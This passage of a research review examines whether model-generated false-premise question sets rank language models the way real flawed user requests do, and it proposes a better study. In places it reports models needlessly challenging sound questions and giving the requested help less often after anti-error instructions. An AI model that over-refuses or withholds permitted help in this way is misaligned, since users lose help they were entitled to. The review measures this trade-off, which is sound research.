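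Sixteen people with experience in language research compared generated and human-written questions without knowing which were which. They often preferred the generated ones because those followed the guidelines more closely. Expert approval therefore doesn't guarantee that a generated question is as hard as a human one. Human writers also bent the rules and added "extra flair", which may have helped make their questions difficult.

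An even larger gap appears in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026), a study of a university chatbot that finds web pages to answer students' questions. The researchers used Google's Gemini Notebook to write 1,851 questions from the faculty's pages and collected 322 real ones from 89 students. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the real ones, one of which was just "Timetable?"

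The search systems put the right page in their top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, but for only 53% to 55% of the 165 real student questions that a single page could answer. The other real questions were too vague, or depended on live data or the student's own circumstances. So many of the students' questions were about the same few topics that a program returning the same five popular pages every time would have scored 54.5%, as well as any of the search systems.

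None of the reading or search questions in these studies was designed to have a false premise, so the studies are evidence only by analogy. They suggest that obscure facts make generated questions harder than real ones and that clear, complete wording makes them easier, so a designer can't correct for the difference by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

### Rankings

The best support for generated tests comes from *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained and tested 20 question-answering methods from 2016 to 2020 on 32 datasets. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of method pairs ranked in the same order on two datasets minus the share ranked in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

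Tests written by people mostly ranked the methods similarly. SQuAD, a popular set of questions about Wikipedia articles, had a τ between 0.77 and 0.94 with five others. More surprisingly, a test that a program assembled from Wikidata triples also ranked the methods much as SQuAD did. Its passages were strings of facts such as "Mae Jemison profession astronaut", and its questions were similar fragments with a blank to fill in.

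Two other artificial tests did worse. bAbI consists of simple stories about people moving around a simulated world. Most methods either solved a task almost perfectly or did little better than chance, so their scores gave little basis for ranking them. The other test used passages of random words. It ranked older methods well but failed for those first trained on large amounts of text, including the predecessors of today's chatbots.

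Liu and colleagues think the Wikidata test worked because it required some of the same skills as the human-written ones. The program often used different names for the same person or relation in the passage and the question, so a method couldn't succeed by matching words alone. When they removed the alternative names, every method scored almost perfectly.

By the same reasoning, a false-premise test full of absurd swaps would be a poor way to rank strong models. The comparison is limited, though, because these methods were trained on each dataset before being tested on it, and every answer was in the passage. A chatbot answering a false-premise question has to detect an error that nobody has pointed out, using what it learned in training.

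Later results with language models are less consistent. On DROP, the five models that Gill and colleagues tested ranked in the same order on the original and generated questions. On CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last on the original questions to first on the generated ones, and τ works out to −0.2. Llama 3.3 70B went from first to last on the strictest measure, which requires a model to answer a question correctly for all four versions of a passage. The published percentages imply only about 43 original and 44 generated groups of questions on that measure, so some of the change in ranking is probably due to chance.

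van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, studied chatbots that look things up in a set of documents. They compared questions written by people with questions written by GPT-4o, on four sets of documents. The two kinds of question usually agreed on which search settings worked best, with an average τ of 0.84 when the researchers graded answers by BLEU, a measure of word overlap. They agreed poorly on which language model was best, and sometimes reversed the order. The researchers suspect that the generated questions were too different from the human ones, and that their style favoured certain models.

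The discouraging half of this result is the relevant one, because false-premise tests usually compare language models. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers compared only four search settings and five language models.

Kucia and Gawlik also found that a "hybrid" search method, which combines matching by meaning with matching by keyword, beat matching by meaning alone on generated questions, 89.6% to 84.9%. On real questions it was slightly behind, 52.7% to 54.5%. They call this an inversion, but the gap on real questions is only three out of 165, so it would be more accurate to say that the hybrid method's advantage disappeared. This matters because the hybrid method is slower, taking 2.7 seconds per question instead of 1.6.

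### AbstentionBench's unused evidence

AbstentionBench comes closest to having the data needed to answer this question. It includes four sets of false-premise questions: real search queries from (QA)², questions people wrote for the purpose from FalseQA, and parts of two broader collections, KUQ and CoCoNot. Language models wrote most of CoCoNot. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and charted the results for each set, but don't report how well results on the natural and model-written sets agree.

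In the one relevant comparison they mention, OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on both the natural questions in (QA)² and the mostly model-written false-premise questions in CoCoNot, although GPT-4o did better on average across the whole benchmark. For this pair of models, at least, the two sets give the same ranking.

The code is public, so the full correlation would be fairly easy to calculate. It wouldn't directly apply to questions made by swapping names in triples, though, because none of the four sets comes from a knowledge base. The 20 models are also less varied than their number suggests, since 13 are versions of Llama 3 or derived from it. Eleven have average scores between 0.63 and 0.71, so small changes in score could reorder them.

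Before building Cancer-Myth, Zhu, Chen and colleagues had three cancer doctors rate the overall quality of models' answers to 25 real questions from a support website. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 3.91. On Cancer-Myth the order was reversed, with GPT-4-Turbo correcting 15.4% of the false premises and Gemini 27.2%. We can conclude little from this reversal about whether Cancer-Myth predicts how models handle real false premises, because a model can give better advice in general and still be worse at noticing them.

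### Reactions to a fix

The evidence is better here because Wang and colleagues tested the same methods, with the same models and judge, on natural questions from (QA)² and CREPE, generated questions from Syn-(QA)², and Cancer-Myth. All four sets showed a trade-off between catching false premises and accepting true ones, and FP Identification had the worst weighted score on each. A developer who tested only on Syn-(QA)² would have correctly expected this method to needlessly correct many natural questions.

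The details carry over less well. The table gives the percentage of true premises each model accepted in Wang and colleagues' fact-checking test, without passages and with the four most relevant passages.

| Model | Syn-(QA)², no passages | Syn-(QA)², four passages | Cancer-Myth, no passages | Cancer-Myth, four passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22.7 | 44.3 | 22.4 | 42.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 15.0 | 42.3 | 17.2 | 8.6 |
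| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.0 | 32.0 | 15.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 9.0 | 43.0 | 23.3 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.0 | 67.7 | 32.8 | 26.7 |

The passages helped all four small models on Syn-(QA)², but only Llama on Cancer-Myth. The paper describes the small models as doing best with some passages, which is mostly false for Cancer-Myth. The type of premise probably explains the difference. A Wikipedia article about an actor may well name the actor's relatives, but an article about a cancer is less likely to confirm something specific to one patient's treatment. A developer who added passages because they helped on the Wikidata questions would have made three of the four small models slightly worse at accepting true premises about cancer.

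The ranking doesn't carry over either. Without passages, Gemini comes first on both sets, but the other four models are ordered so differently that τ for all five is exactly 0. This comparison shows that two tests of the same ability can disagree when their subjects and styles differ. It can't show how well Syn-(QA)² predicts the way models handle real requests, because Cancer-Myth isn't a set of real requests.

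Retrieval also had an uneven effect on full answers. Adding search results to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy at detecting false premises in Syn-(QA)² by about 12.5 points. But when Sambara and colleagues gave their five models relevant medical passages, all five corrected false assumptions less often, and MedGemma's correction rate fell from 71% to 36%. The models also gave the requested help less often, so the passages weren't purely harmful, but the Syn-(QA)² result didn't predict the drop in corrections.

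Telling a model to look for errors is another fix with inconsistent results. It made Llama 3.1 8B challenge most of the false premises in CREPE. On MedRedFlag, an instruction to identify false assumptions before answering changed the correction rate by between −7 and +6 points, depending on the model. This may be partly because the models already corrected 50% to 88% of the posts without the instruction and had less room to improve. The instruction made four of the five models at least somewhat less likely to give the requested help. Qwen3's rate of giving that help fell the most, from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5's hardly changed.

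Wagner tested several ways of getting a model to report that a question is faulty, including asking it outright. Methods that worked on SelfAware, whose two kinds of question come from different sources, did poorly on CREPE, whose questions come from Reddit. A developer who tested these methods only on SelfAware would therefore have overestimated how well they work on Reddit questions. When asked directly whether a CREPE question was sound, four models reached an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.67, and Qwen 2.5 3B scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Qwen 2.5 7B gave sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and false-premise questions 0.84.

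### A study that would answer the question

The obvious study would give the same group of models a generated test and a set of real flawed requests, then correlate the two scores. To make the result easy to interpret, it would need:

- **Matched topics.** If the generated questions are about films and the real ones about medicine, a low correlation may only mean that some models know more medicine.
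- **Sound items in both sets.** Without them, models that object too readily would inflate the correlation.
- **One judge and one scale.** People should check the judge separately on each set, because it may grade short trivia answers more accurately than long medical ones.
- **Separate scores for correcting the error and for giving the requested help.** MedRedFlag shows how far apart these can be.
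- **An ordinary knowledge test as a baseline.** Strong models tend to do well on everything, so the generated test should predict the handling of real requests better than a trivia quiz does.

The researchers would also have to allow for noise in the models' scores. The reliability of a score is the expected correlation between the models' scores on two sets of questions of the same kind. It equals the variance of the models' true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. On 100 questions, a model that gets about half of them right has a standard error of 5 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8. If the models are closer together, with a standard deviation of 4 points, it drops to 16/(16 + 25), or about 0.39.

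Unreliable scores make two tests look less related than they are. The standard correction is

*r*_true = *r*_observed / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

With an observed correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the corrected correlation is 0.6/√0.56, or about 0.8. Without the correction, researchers might reject a fairly good generated test because their set of real requests was too small.

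The number of models is a bigger problem. To find the margin of error for a correlation, statisticians first convert it to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models. For *r* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, *z* is 0.69 and its standard error is 0.24. The 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.22 to 1.17, which converts back to correlations of about 0.2 to 0.8.

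If the correlation were 0.2, the generated test would explain about 4% of the variance between models on real requests and would be nearly useless for choosing one. At 0.8, it would explain 64% and be quite helpful. Twenty models are too few to distinguish these cases. With 50 models, the confidence interval would be about 0.39 to 0.75, and narrowing it to 0.1 on either side of the estimate would take roughly 160. Several versions of Llama don't count as fully independent models, so the real requirement is higher. Correcting for reliability doesn't make the estimate more precise, because it increases the interval's width along with the estimate.

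Comparing premises instead of models would be more practical. Researchers could take several hundred real flawed requests and reduce each one to a short question with the same false premise. The post about the bump would become "What is the best treatment for the lymphoma under my arm?" They would then give a model both versions. If it corrected the short question but not the full post, the story around the error must have caused the failure, since the premise is the same.

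The reverse test would put the false premise from a bare question into a longer message, such as one about planning a trip to see where Lennon died that mentions Liverpool only in passing, and compare the two replies. Because each model is compared with itself, a few hundred pairs would be enough to measure the effect even for a single model. Researchers could also use the same pairs to check whether a fix works equally well on both versions.

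This would not work for some requests. The woman with the sore toe has misjudged her own situation, so there is no wrong name to put in a short question. Researchers could directly estimate how much a test built from a knowledge base leaves out by recording how many real requests are like hers.
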